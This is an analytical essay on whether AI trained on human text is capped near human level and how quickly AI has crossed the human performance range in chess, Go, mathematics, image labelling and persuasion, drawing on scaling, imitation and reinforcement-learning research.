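Trends for the whole field cover many designs, but they can also change. Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index sped up in 2024, so a forecast fitted to earlier scores would have been much too low by 2026.

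Scaling laws are most useful when a developer keeps the design, data and training method nearly constant and increases compute severalfold. If the developer has also tested people and its last few models on the same tasks, it can reasonably guess whether the next model will outperform people. For a design that nobody has trained at scale, the developer would have to measure both the new scaling curve and the point at which the model matches people.

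## Whether learning from human data limits a system to human level

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote. If a model can't surpass the people it imitates, more compute would only bring it closer to them, and general AI built this way would come out near human level.

### The ceiling argument

Roger Dearnaley argues for such a limit in *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*. ("FOOM" is slang for an AI rapidly improving itself until it is far beyond human level.) In pre-training, a language model learns to predict whatever the writer wrote next, including mistakes. A larger model may imitate an ordinary person better than any novelist could, but it would still be imitating someone of ordinary ability.

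A developer can ask the model to write like someone more intelligent, which works as long as the training text includes examples. The internet contains plenty of writing by people with IQs up to about 145 and a little by people with IQs near 160, but none by anyone with an IQ of 1,000. Dearnaley guesses that a model could extrapolate to an IQ of 180, perhaps 220, and at most 240. Beyond that, it would have to work out what someone would write if they had ideas no human has had and had learned from equally brilliant teachers. He compares this to Hollywood's portrayals of geniuses, which he finds extremely unrealistic.

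Dearnaley therefore puts the ceiling somewhat above human level. He also expects models to learn to write in one go text that takes groups of people months of editing, such as scientific papers.

To go further, a developer could have the best model write a new internet and train its successor on that. Dearnaley assumes that a system k times as intelligent needs at least k times as much text, and that each piece costs k times as much to produce, so the total cost rises with k². Going from an IQ of 100 to 240 would then cost about 5.8 times as much as having the less intelligent system write the original internet. The calculation is shaky, because IQ scores only rank people, so a score of 240 doesn't mean 2.4 times the intelligence of a score of 100. But the main argument, that nobody far more intelligent than us has left any writing for a model to learn from, doesn't depend on these numbers.

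### Predicting text and writing it

Yudkowsky objects that predicting text can take more intelligence than writing it. Suppose someone multiplies the prime numbers 83 and 97 and posts "8,051 = 83 × 97". The writer only had to multiply, but a model that has read as far as the equals sign has to factor 8,051 to predict the rest. A computer can still easily multiply primes hundreds of digits long, but no computer in use can factor the product. Scientific papers can pose a similar problem, because the scientists observed the result of their experiment, while the model has to predict it from the description of the method.

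This shows that the training task isn't capped at human level, and a perfect predictor would be far more intelligent than the people it predicted. But it doesn't show how much of the task a model will learn. One critic imagines a game of rock paper scissors in which players can see their opponent's next move in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a player who ignores the encrypted move and chooses at random still wins a third of the time. Similarly, language models can reduce their loss much more easily by learning grammar, facts and common arguments than by learning to factor enormous numbers.

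How a model reaches its answers also matters. A model asked how a news story will turn out could predict the outcome directly or first write out the reasoning of a person thinking about it. If writing out the reasoning improves its predictions, part of the model's ability comes from steps it has copied from people. Models perform much better when they can reason before answering, which suggests that such steps matter a good deal, although developers now also shape them with reinforcement learning.

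### Five ways to beat the people one imitates

An imitator can do better than its teachers even if it learns only to predict what they would say. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, shows how with a simple mathematical model. Each question has features q₁ to qₚ, which are either 1 or −1, and its correct answer is

a = q₁w₁ + q₂w₂ + … + qₚwₚ

where the weights w describe how the world works. People see the answers to some questions and use them to estimate the weights. They then write down questions and answers, from which a computer makes its own estimate. The computer never observes the world directly. If it learns from one person who writes down everything she has seen, and starts with the same assumptions as she did, it will answer every question exactly as she would.

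Cunningham identifies five ways for the computer to do better than this. The simplest is to cancel out random errors. Suppose 25 experts answer a yes-or-no question, each has a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least 13 of them are right is

P = Σ C(25, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4²⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.85

where the sum runs from k = 13 to 25 and C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose k experts out of 25. A model that always gave the most common answer would be right about 85% of the time, although it had learned from people who were right only 60% of the time.

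Experts' errors often aren't independent, because experts read the same textbooks and learn from one another. Suppose a shared misconception makes all 25 wrong on a fifth of the questions, while on the rest each is right 75% of the time. Each expert is still right 60% of the time overall, but the majority is right only about 80% of the time, and adding more experts can't raise that above 80%. Voting can even do worse than a single expert. On questions where each expert has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of 25 is right about 15% of the time.

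An AI can also benefit from human specialisation. People tend to write about what they know, so an AI that predicts the usual answer will sound like a hydrologist on water and an entomologist on insects, which few people can do. This benefit disappears on subjects where the least knowledgeable people write the most. In Cunningham's model, it also disappears if everyone writes about everything, because the AI then learns an average of expert and inexpert opinion.

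Interpolation, which combines what different people know, can answer questions that none of them could. For example, one farmer might have harvested 8 tonnes of a crop from a field with irrigation and fertiliser, and 4 tonnes from a similar field with fertiliser alone. Another farmer growing the same crop might also have harvested 8 tonnes with both, but 6 tonnes with irrigation alone. Neither knows what a field with no irrigation or fertiliser would yield. A model that has read both farmers' records can subtract 4 tonnes for the missing irrigation and 2 for the missing fertiliser, and predict 2 tonnes. The prediction will be right if the two effects add together, as they do in Cunningham's equation.

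A computer may also start with better assumptions (priors) about what patterns to expect. Cunningham suggests that a model trained on astronomical records might pick up a cycle that no astronomer had noticed. It might repeat the astronomers' answer when asked where Venus would be on 16 June, but give a better one when given the start of an observation record for that date to continue. He knew of no clear case in which a language model had beaten people this way. But simple statistical formulas have outperformed clinical experts at some predictions since the 1950s.

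Finally, a model can use tacit knowledge, which people use but can't explain. Many people recognise a good summary but couldn't write one. A model that has learned to predict their judgements can look for a summary they would rate highly. Cunningham cites a study in which people preferred such a model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, though he notes that the human writers may have been trying to meet different criteria.

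How far these advantages take a model depends on what counts as beating people. Cunningham distinguishes four standards.

| Standard | The AI's typical error is smaller than |
|---|---|
| Weak | The average error of individual people |
| Medium | The error of everyone's averaged answer |
| Strong | The error of the best single person |
| Super-strong | The error of whoever does best on each question |

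Cunningham thinks imitation can easily meet all but the super-strong standard by cancelling errors and combining specialisms. A system that met the strong standard might know as much about rivers as a good hydrologist and as much about beetles as a good entomologist. It could then beat any one person across all subjects without telling either specialist anything new. To beat the best specialist on each question, it would need interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge. When he wrote, Cunningham couldn't think of a clear question that a language model could answer accurately and no human could.

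### Chess models trained on weak players

Chess ratings let researchers test whether a model can outperform the players it learned to imitate. For their 2024 paper *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained small transformers on games from Lichess, a free chess website. Each model saw only games between players below a certain rating. It received the moves as text, without the rules or a picture of the board, and learned to predict what came next. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty.

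| Highest rating in the training games | Model's best rating |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 1,500 |
| 1,300 | About 1,500 |
| 1,500 | No clear improvement on 1,500 |

Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent should win about 95% of the points available in their games. The first model was therefore far better than anyone whose games it was trained on.

This worked only when the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, was low. At a temperature of 1, a model picks each move as often as it predicts people would play it, blunders included. The paper proves that, under simplifying assumptions, a perfect imitator playing this way can't beat the best player it learned from. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability, which amounts to a majority vote among the players. Most of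 the benefit came from a few positions where many players blunder, but in different ways.

The training games also had to be varied enough. Stronger players' moves in common positions varied less, which may be why the third model failed to play better than the players it learned from. *Transcendence* suggests that one can think of a 1,000-rated player as a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but can't think of a 1,500-rated player as a 2,000-rated player who makes random mistakes.

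The result shows that a model can exceed its best teacher, but it doesn't show that imitation can take a model far beyond the best humans. The benefit had already disappeared at a rating of 1,500, which is where Lichess starts new players. The paper warns that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

### Go with and without human games

DeepMind's AlphaGo program first learned to imitate strong human Go players by predicting their moves in about 30 million positions from their games, then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

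AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, used no human games. It started with the rules and random moves, and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won all 100 games against the version that had trained for several months and defeated Lee Sedol. A larger AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals.

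DeepMind also trained a similar network to imitate human moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day of training. Human games had helped the first AlphaGo get started, but they weren't necessary for superhuman play, and how well a network predicted human moves was a poor measure of how well it played.

AlphaGo Zero improved by learning from its own searches. Before each move, its neural network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win, and the program used these estimates to explore how the game might continue. The search usually found better moves than the network alone. Training then adjusted the network to match the search results more closely and to predict the eventual winner, which improved the next search.

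This was possible because the rules of Go determine who wins, so no person has to judge the quality of play. A computer can also simulate the game perfectly and play millions of games in a few days. The program always had an opponent of its own strength, which kept the games difficult enough to learn from. Someone who wanted to train an AI to run a hospital this way would have none of these advantages. People disagree about what makes a hospital well run, no simulator captures how patients and staff behave, and a bad decision may take years to show its effects.

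Cunningham doesn't count self-play as imitation, because the program learns from who wins instead of from what a person would have done. AlphaGo Zero, which learned by self-play, is therefore not evidence that imitation can exceed human level, but it shows that a developer with a reliable measure of success may not need imitation.

### What reinforcement learning adds to a language model

Reinforcement learning also lets language models learn from their own successes, at least on mathematics and programming problems, where software can check the answers. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, a language model starts with what it learned from human text. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives the model new abilities or only draws out those it already has.

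Much of the dispute is about a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A high pass@1 means that the model solves problems reliably, while a high pass@256 means that it can solve many problems, even if only rarely. One score can rise while the other falls, as in this invented example with two problems.

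| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt on problem A | 10% | 90% |
| Success per attempt on problem B | 1% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 5.5% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 96% | 50% |

The training has made the model far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the model can no longer solve problem B.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their starting models when given few attempts at a problem, but worse when given tens or hundreds. This held in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics test, a starting model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. The starting models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models solved. Yue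 and colleagues concluded that the starting model sets the limit on what this kind of training can achieve. A late 2026 experiment, *What Broke & Why*, produced a similar result with a 14-billion-parameter model. The share of problems it solved in one attempt rose by 2.1 points, while the share it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

One objection is that pass@k rewards lucky guesses. Every answer on the AIME mathematics competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of being right at least once. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt as successful only if its reasoning was also correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning beat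 the same model before that training at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

This weakens the original finding but doesn't overturn it. Wen and colleagues relied on another AI model to judge the reasoning, although they checked some of its judgements by hand. Yue and colleagues read solutions to some of the hardest problems and found that, for most of them, the starting model had reached the answer by valid reasoning at least once. Lucky guesses are also unlikely to explain Yue and colleagues' programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

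### Problems a model never solves

There is a simple reason that reinforcement learning might fail to extend a model's abilities. A common method has the model attempt a problem several times and compares each attempt with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries has less than a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in a group of eight.

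In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) overcame this by giving models a few worked solutions to problems at or just beyond the limit of their ability. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, compared with a fall of 0.5 points under ordinary reinforcement learning. The worked solutions came from a teacher, so this method can't help a developer whose model is already better than every available teacher.

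Training can give partial credit without a teacher. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model initially couldn't solve any of a family of programming problems. The researchers first rewarded it for each test its programs passed, then only for programs that passed every test. After a long period with little progress, the model suddenly found the key strategy and went on to solve nearly all the problems.

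A model can also build new methods out of steps it already knows. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model to simplify strings of letters using fixed rules. One rule might replace "ae" with "c" and another replace "bc" with "a". Some problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within the model's output limit. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts, because it had learned valid shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a". A language model with 4 billion parameters also learned similar shortcuts for simplifying logical circuits.

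Other experiments show how much this depends on what the model has already learned. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model trained on examples of two-part problems then learned, through reinforcement learning, to solve problems with three to five parts. Without those examples, reinforcement learning produced no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models improved on the kinds of mathematics problems they were trained on but still scored near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

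Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer an explanation for many of these results. They trained small models on arithmetic problems with up to ten operations. Reinforcement learning on those same problems made the models more reliable but didn't increase the number they could solve in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations extended what they could solve, including to problems with 15 to 20. It seems to add abilities when the training problems are slightly too hard for the model, but not when they are familiar or far out of reach. Ordinary mathematics and programming tests cover material that models have already seen often, which may be why Yue and colleagues found no new abilities.

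Even when reinforcement learning makes a big difference to scores, it may change only a few decisions. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let a model without this training write most of each answer and used the trained model's choice of word only where the two disagreed, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Just making the untrained model start with "Alright" recovered 35%. So, at least in this experiment, the untrained model already had most of what it needed and only had to choose better at a few important points.

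Most of these experiments used far smaller models and much less training than leading developers use, so they can't show how far reinforcement learning will go. They also compare a model with an earlier version of itself, not with people. If reinforcement learning only draws out existing abilities, the trained model is limited to what the original could do, but that may already include things no human can do. Like the model that read both farmers' records, the original might combine facts that no single person knows, but get it right only once in a thousand attempts. Training it to do so reliably would produce a superhuman ability without adding anything the original model lacked.

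### Mathematics beyond the known answers

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence of whether AI can go beyond what people already know, because experts or software can check a new result. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult problems, shows how quickly AI has caught up with specialists. The best model solved about 5% of its hardest section, Tier 4, at its launch in July 2025. Epoch AI later corrected errors in the collection and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The model also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the section saturated.

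A perfect score on these problems would show that one system can cover the specialities of many mathematicians, which is close to Cunningham's strong standard. But because people wrote the problems and knew the answers, it would leave open whether AI can discover something new.

Open problems are a harder test. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, and in a run with a fixed budget, GPT-6 Astra solved two out of 68. This 3% success rate doesn't put the model below human level, since all 68 problems had been open for years. The two solutions don't show that it is better than the best mathematicians either, because some of Erdős's problems have received little attention. A model may also find an old solution that others have overlooked. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, but it had found the answers in existing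 papers.

Researchers can have more confidence in a new proof if a computer has checked it in Lean. They still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, since proving a different statement wouldn't establish the result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. It warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, so the manuscripts can't all be counted as verified discoveries. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also has a computer-checkable version, but it doesn't clearly show what AI can do alone, because Levent Alpoge worked on it with Claude.

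These results are hard to reconcile with a general limit at the level of the training text, but they come from a field that Dearnaley had already described as a possible exception. In a later addition to his essay, he wrote that AI might become far better than people at mathematics, and perhaps programming, because software can quickly check the model's work. He doubted that the same approach would work across science, where it takes much longer to find out whether research is correct and valuable.

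## How wide the human range is and how long AI takes to cross it

How long AI stays near human level depends partly on how much people differ in ability. A system that has just matched the least capable people will soon surpass the most capable if the gap between them is small, but it could take decades if the gap is large.

### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky thinks humans are nearly alike in intelligence. In *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, he argues that people picture intelligence as a line from the village idiot to Einstein because they only deal socially with other humans. He draws a longer line that begins with a mouse and a chimpanzee and continues far beyond any human, and he puts the village idiot and Einstein at almost the same point on it. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and the genetic differences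 between them may be minor, whereas a chimpanzee's brain is much more different from either of theirs.

Scott Alexander explained what this would mean for AI in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, a 2017 post on his blog Slate Star Codex. If the average person and Einstein are as close together as Yudkowsky thinks, AI that matched a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030 might match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. Someone who expected each step to take a decade would not expect it to match Einstein until 2050.

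When Yudkowsky showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein should be far to the right. Yudkowsky attributes the disagreement to his own early reading of science fiction, where he met the idea of a brain the size of Jupiter, and he admits that fiction isn't evidence. His comparison of brains is better evidence, but it measures how much two brains differ, which may not show how hard it is for an engineer to get from one to the other.

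### Grace's rocket cars

Katja Grace, a researcher at the AI Impacts project, made this objection in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015). She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look almost identical, though some can do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. An enthusiast building a car at home notices how similar they are and concludes that once the home-made car reaches two miles an hour, it will soon be as fast as the best of them.

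The enthusiast is wrong because the slow cars are rocket cars with a broken part, such as a fuel tank. Repairing one might take an afternoon because nearly all the design work is done. Getting from the first car that could do two miles an hour to a rocket car took about two centuries. Similarly, the most intelligent people may have better copies of the same brain design as everyone else. An AI developer whose system matches a severely impaired person doesn't have a working design to restore.

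Grace suggests that harmful mutations could explain much of the variation in human intelligence. New mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection removes them at a rate that depends on how much harm they do. The balance between the two determines the amount of variation, which would be about the same whether improving on the human brain were easy or nearly impossible. The variation is therefore weak evidence about which is true. She allows for an exception if the harm a typical mutation does is closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly more intelligent human.

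Grace's most extreme example is a dead person, whose brain can closely resemble a living one. Computers surpassed dead people long ago without then quickly surpassing living ones. One reader replied that a dead brain lacks electrical activity, which matters more than its structure. Grace agreed that this difference was important, and said that intelligent and unintelligent brains must also differ in important ways that aren't obvious from their structure.

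The same reader asked whether computers might quickly become better copies of one design. Grace thought it would be strange for developers to have a good design but only broken copies of it, since leading AI is by definition the best that anyone has built. That was a reasonable answer in 2015, but it is less convincing now that developers routinely train one architecture at several sizes. A small model is in some ways a weak copy of a design that could do much better, and its developer can improve it by paying for more compute. That may be expensive, but it doesn't take two centuries. Grace's reply therefore removes one reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly, but it gives no reason to think the crossing would be slow.

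### Alexander's explanations

Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument very convincing. Then he saw AI Impacts' data, which showed that chess programs took about fifty years to get from the level of the worst human players to that of the best. In his post, he tries to reconcile the argument with the data.

He likes Grace's explanation but thinks it leaves out too much. Mutations can explain why people differ, but the gap between a mouse and an average person still seems to him immeasurably greater than the gap between that person and Einstein.

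Another possibility is that most people use very little of their brain's power for tasks like chess. Alexander imagines a girl with a $5,000 gaming computer that her parents have locked to run only the building game Minecraft. When she needs a calculator, she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it does a few operations a second on a machine capable of billions. Brains that evolved for swinging through trees may have to play chess in a similarly roundabout way, and strong players may have found a way to use more of the machine. If so, a beginner and a champion could differ hugely in skill even though their brains are nearly identical. Alexander offers driving as a counterexample. It uses abilities that evolution did give us, such as recognising objects and coordinating movement, yet his impression in 2017 was that self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers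 and the best.

AI might also seem to stay in the human range because it is far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. A self-driving car has faster reflexes than any human driver but may cope badly with ice or an animal on the road. Alexander thinks this is true, but finds it surprising that the average of these strengths and weaknesses falls within the human range so often.

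Finally, the human range may be enormous. Alexander invents a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If a project took five years to reach the chimpanzee's score and continued at the same pace, it would need another 45 years to reach Einstein's, including more than 37 years between the village idiot and Einstein.

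He finds weak support for this in brain size. In one sample of 46 men, brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while a chimpanzee's is between 275 and 500. The gap of 450 between the smallest and largest human brains is almost as big as the gap of 550 between the smallest human brain and a large chimpanzee's. Most harmful mutations probably make a brain work less well without making it smaller, so size may understate how much people vary.

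If AI kept improving at a steady rate, it would take longer to cross a wide human range. But Alexander points out that a wide range would also mean evolution had increased intelligence enormously in a short time, which suggests that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design works. He compares intelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger. We can't tell from any of these explanations how long a crossing takes, so we have to look at the historical record.

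### Crossing times and their end points

AI Impacts has estimated how long AI took to cross the human range in several tasks. The table adds an estimate from *AI Performance on Human Tasks* for limit poker, in which bet sizes are fixed.

| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | A program plays like a beginner (1957) | A program's rating passes that of every human (2006) | 49 |
| Draughts | A program appears on television (about 1956) | A program wins the world title match (1994) | About 38 |
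| Go | Programs already beat beginners (by 1987) | AlphaGo beats the top-ranked player (2017) | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | A program can beat a new player (1998) | AlphaStar beats a strong professional (2018) | About 21 |
| Limit poker | A program plays better than average (1997) | A program becomes practically unbeatable (2015) | 18 |
| ImageNet | A program beats untrained people (2012) | A program beats a trained person (2015) | 3 |

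The chess estimate depends on Elo ratings, which use the difference between two players' ratings to predict how often one will beat the other. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts with a 1957 program rated about 800, a beginner's level. That figure comes from a graph by Moravec, who gave no source for it. The end point is more reliable. In 2006, the program Rybka was rated 2,902, above the highest human rating, Magnus Carlsen's 2,882 in 2014. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* instead ends the crossing in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. That shortens the crossing to 40 years, although winning one match doesn't prove that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall.

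The evidence about early draughts programs is even thinner. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* infers that Arthur Samuel's program played at least as well as a beginner in 1956, partly from a story that IBM's share price rose after a demonstration to shareholders. In 1962, the program beat a man whom IBM described as a former state champion, but he didn't win that title until four years later. The date when programs overtook the best human players is also debatable. In 1994, the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had cancer.

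Korzekwa (2020) ends the StarCraft crossing with AlphaStar's victory over a player who had apparently come 13th in that year's championship circuit, not with a victory over the best human. AlphaStar was also playing StarCraft II, whereas the estimate for beginners is about the original game and comes from private conversations with people who write programs for it.

Go is the clearest example of how much the measured crossing time depends on the starting point. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, counts from programs that could beat beginners and finds that the crossing took over thirty years. Alexander had earlier made it sound sudden: as late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, and by March 2016 AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol. Both accounts are accurate, because AI took decades to get through the amateur levels but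 only months to get through the professional ones.

Chess programs also seem to cross the human range much faster if only part of the range is counted. An average player has a rating of about 1,500 and a professional about 2,200, and chess programs have gained about 38 points a year. At that rate, going from an average player to a professional would take about 18 years, well under half the time from beginner to champion. An employer who wants to know how long AI will be comparable to their staff would care more about the shorter figure.

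AI crossed the human range by far the fastest on ImageNet, a test in which a program names what is in a photograph, but the human scores come from very few people. Five people took the test without training for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). With five guesses per picture, the median person was wrong 19% of the time, compared with 15.3% for the winning program of 2012. The score for trained humans is the 5.1% error rate of the better of two researchers who had studied the categories. A program beat that score in 2015.

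Nobody practises labelling photographs for twenty years as a grandmaster practises chess, so in those three years AI may have crossed only a small part of the range people could reach with practice. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* uses different end points for the same contest, starting when programs made about twice as many errors as a trained person and ending when they made half as many. On that basis, the crossing took four years, from 2013 to 2017.

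### How much of the range is practice

Chess champions differ from beginners partly in talent and partly in practice. A reader of Grace's *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015) pointed out that these have different implications for AI. Suppose a developer trains a language model on general text, then trains a copy on British history. The copy will answer history questions much better, and it might take twenty years of AI progress before a general model could do as well without the extra training. Those twenty years would measure the value of studying history rather than the range of human talent.

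A fair test of Yudkowsky's claim would compare people who had practised equally. Their chess ratings would probably span a much narrower range than 800 to 2,882, since a typical adult who studied chess seriously for years would play far better than a beginner. The long time AI took to cross the human range in games is therefore weaker evidence against his claim than it first appears.

But practice matters in most paid work too. A newly qualified surgeon and one with twenty years' experience may be equally intelligent, but a hospital still cares a great deal which of them an AI resembles. For a general AI that people use at work, the range that includes training is usually more relevant.

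### From years to orders of magnitude

Crossing times also depend on how fast effective compute grows, and it now grows much faster than it did when chess programs were crossing the human range.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected data on chess programs from 1957 to 2019. The computing power that programs used grew by 38% a year, or 0.14 orders of magnitude, and every tenfold increase went with a gain of 242 rating points. That is about 73 points per doubling. A beginner and the best human are 2,082 points apart, so the width of the range is

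2,082 / 242 ≈ 8.6 orders of magnitude

Crossing that range would take about 61 years at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. It would take less than nine years at tenfold a year, which is Genewein and colleagues' estimate of how fast effective compute now grows.

The 242-point figure is a correlation, and algorithms also improved during those years. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, estimated very roughly that hardware was responsible for half of the progress in chess. Half of 73 is about 36 points per doubling, which fits her later estimate that a chess program gains 30 to 60 points when its hardware doubles. She also made a rough estimate for people of about 300 points per doubling of brain size, based on the weak correlation between brain size and intelligence. The table shows what each figure would imply.

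| Points per doubling | Basis | Width in orders of magnitude | Years at 38% a year | Years at tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Hardware alone, low estimate | 21 | 149 | 21 |
| 60 | Hardware alone, high estimate | 10 | 75 | 10 |
| 73 | Historical correlation | 8.6 | 61 | 8.6 |
| 300 | Human brain size | 2.1 | 15 | 2.1 |

AI actually took 49 years to cross the range, less than it would have needed with better hardware alone, because programmers kept improving the algorithms. Faster growth in compute shortens every crossing in the table by a factor of about seven. But an AI that improved with compute as Grace thinks people improve with brain size would cross the same 2,082-point range in about two years. The last row is the least certain, because Grace calls the correlations behind her figure for people problematic, and doubling brain size isn't the same as doubling training compute.

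A better algorithm can also make the range much narrower. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* describes an experiment with Stockfish 8, a strong modern chess program. The experimenter repeatedly halved the number of positions the program could examine per move and had each version play the next slower one.

| Positions examined per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| 4,300 | 1,903 |
| 17,100 | 2,439 |
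| 68,300 | 2,802 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 |
| 17.5 million | 3,302 |

Quadrupling the computing power adds over 500 rating points when the program examines only a few thousand positions, but increasing it sixteenfold adds fewer than 100 when the program already examines about a million. The ratings come from a chain of games between versions of one program, so errors may have built up, and none of the opponents was human.

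By interpolation, Stockfish 8 needs about 22 times as much computing power to match Carlsen's best rating as to play at 1,903, the level of a good amateur. The historical correlation implies a factor of about 11,000 for the same difference. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, a 22-fold increase would take about 16 months and an 11,000-fold increase about four years. The width of the human range in orders of magnitude of computing power therefore depends on the program as well as on people. If developers find a better design partway through the range, they may cover the rest much faster than the earlier trend suggests.

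These calculations illustrate how growth rates affect crossing times. They don't predict when AI will cross any particular range. The chess figures measure computing power during play, whereas the tenfold rate is for training. Better algorithms account for a large part of the current growth. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the training compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more. If progress in hardware or algorithms slows, the crossing times in the last column will get longer.

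### Mathematics and persuasion

AI recently took about two years to move through the upper part of the human range in competition mathematics. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, contestants under 20 try to solve six very hard problems.

| Year | Best AI result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Four of six problems (Google DeepMind) | Silver medal |
| 2025 | Five of six, 35 points out of 42 (Google DeepMind and OpenAI) | Gold medal, but five contestants had full marks |
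| 2026 | All six, 42 points (claimed by Huawei and Xiaohongshu) | Seven of 666 contestants had full marks |

The 2026 results come from company announcements reported in HotNews.ro's *Două modele AI au obținut 100% la cel mai prestigios concurs* (2026). The companies received the problems after the contestants had finished, and the companies had to submit their answers by a deadline. According to Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026), the organisers graded both sets of answers. An investor claimed full marks for four other systems, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but he ran that test himself and used AI agents to grade it.

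The two years from silver to full marks don't cover the whole human range. A silver medallist is already far better at these problems than almost any adult. Most people would probably score close to zero, so the test can't show when AI passed an ordinary person. It also can't distinguish an excellent student from the best mathematician in the world if both get full marks. The conditions also changed between the two results. The 2024 system took two to three days to solve its four problems, much longer than contestants have, so it reached the silver standard for correct answers but not for speed.

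There is good evidence that AI has passed human experts in persuasion, but little evidence about how long it took. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. AI systems competed with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from the world championships. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose the topics, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

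Most of AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply and how quickly. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. Whether the system performed above expert level therefore depended on those limits. Every conversation was in writing, so the results don't show how AI would compare with a canvasser on the doorstep, who can also use tone of voice and facial expressions.

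### Which tasks get measured

The long crossings come from a small group of tasks. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance*, an index the project labels a stub, lists crossing times for only five tasks. Four are games, and the other is detecting an eye disease. Games may make the human range look wide because they attract serious competitors precisely because practice makes such a difference, and someone who has trained for twenty years will be far ahead of a beginner.

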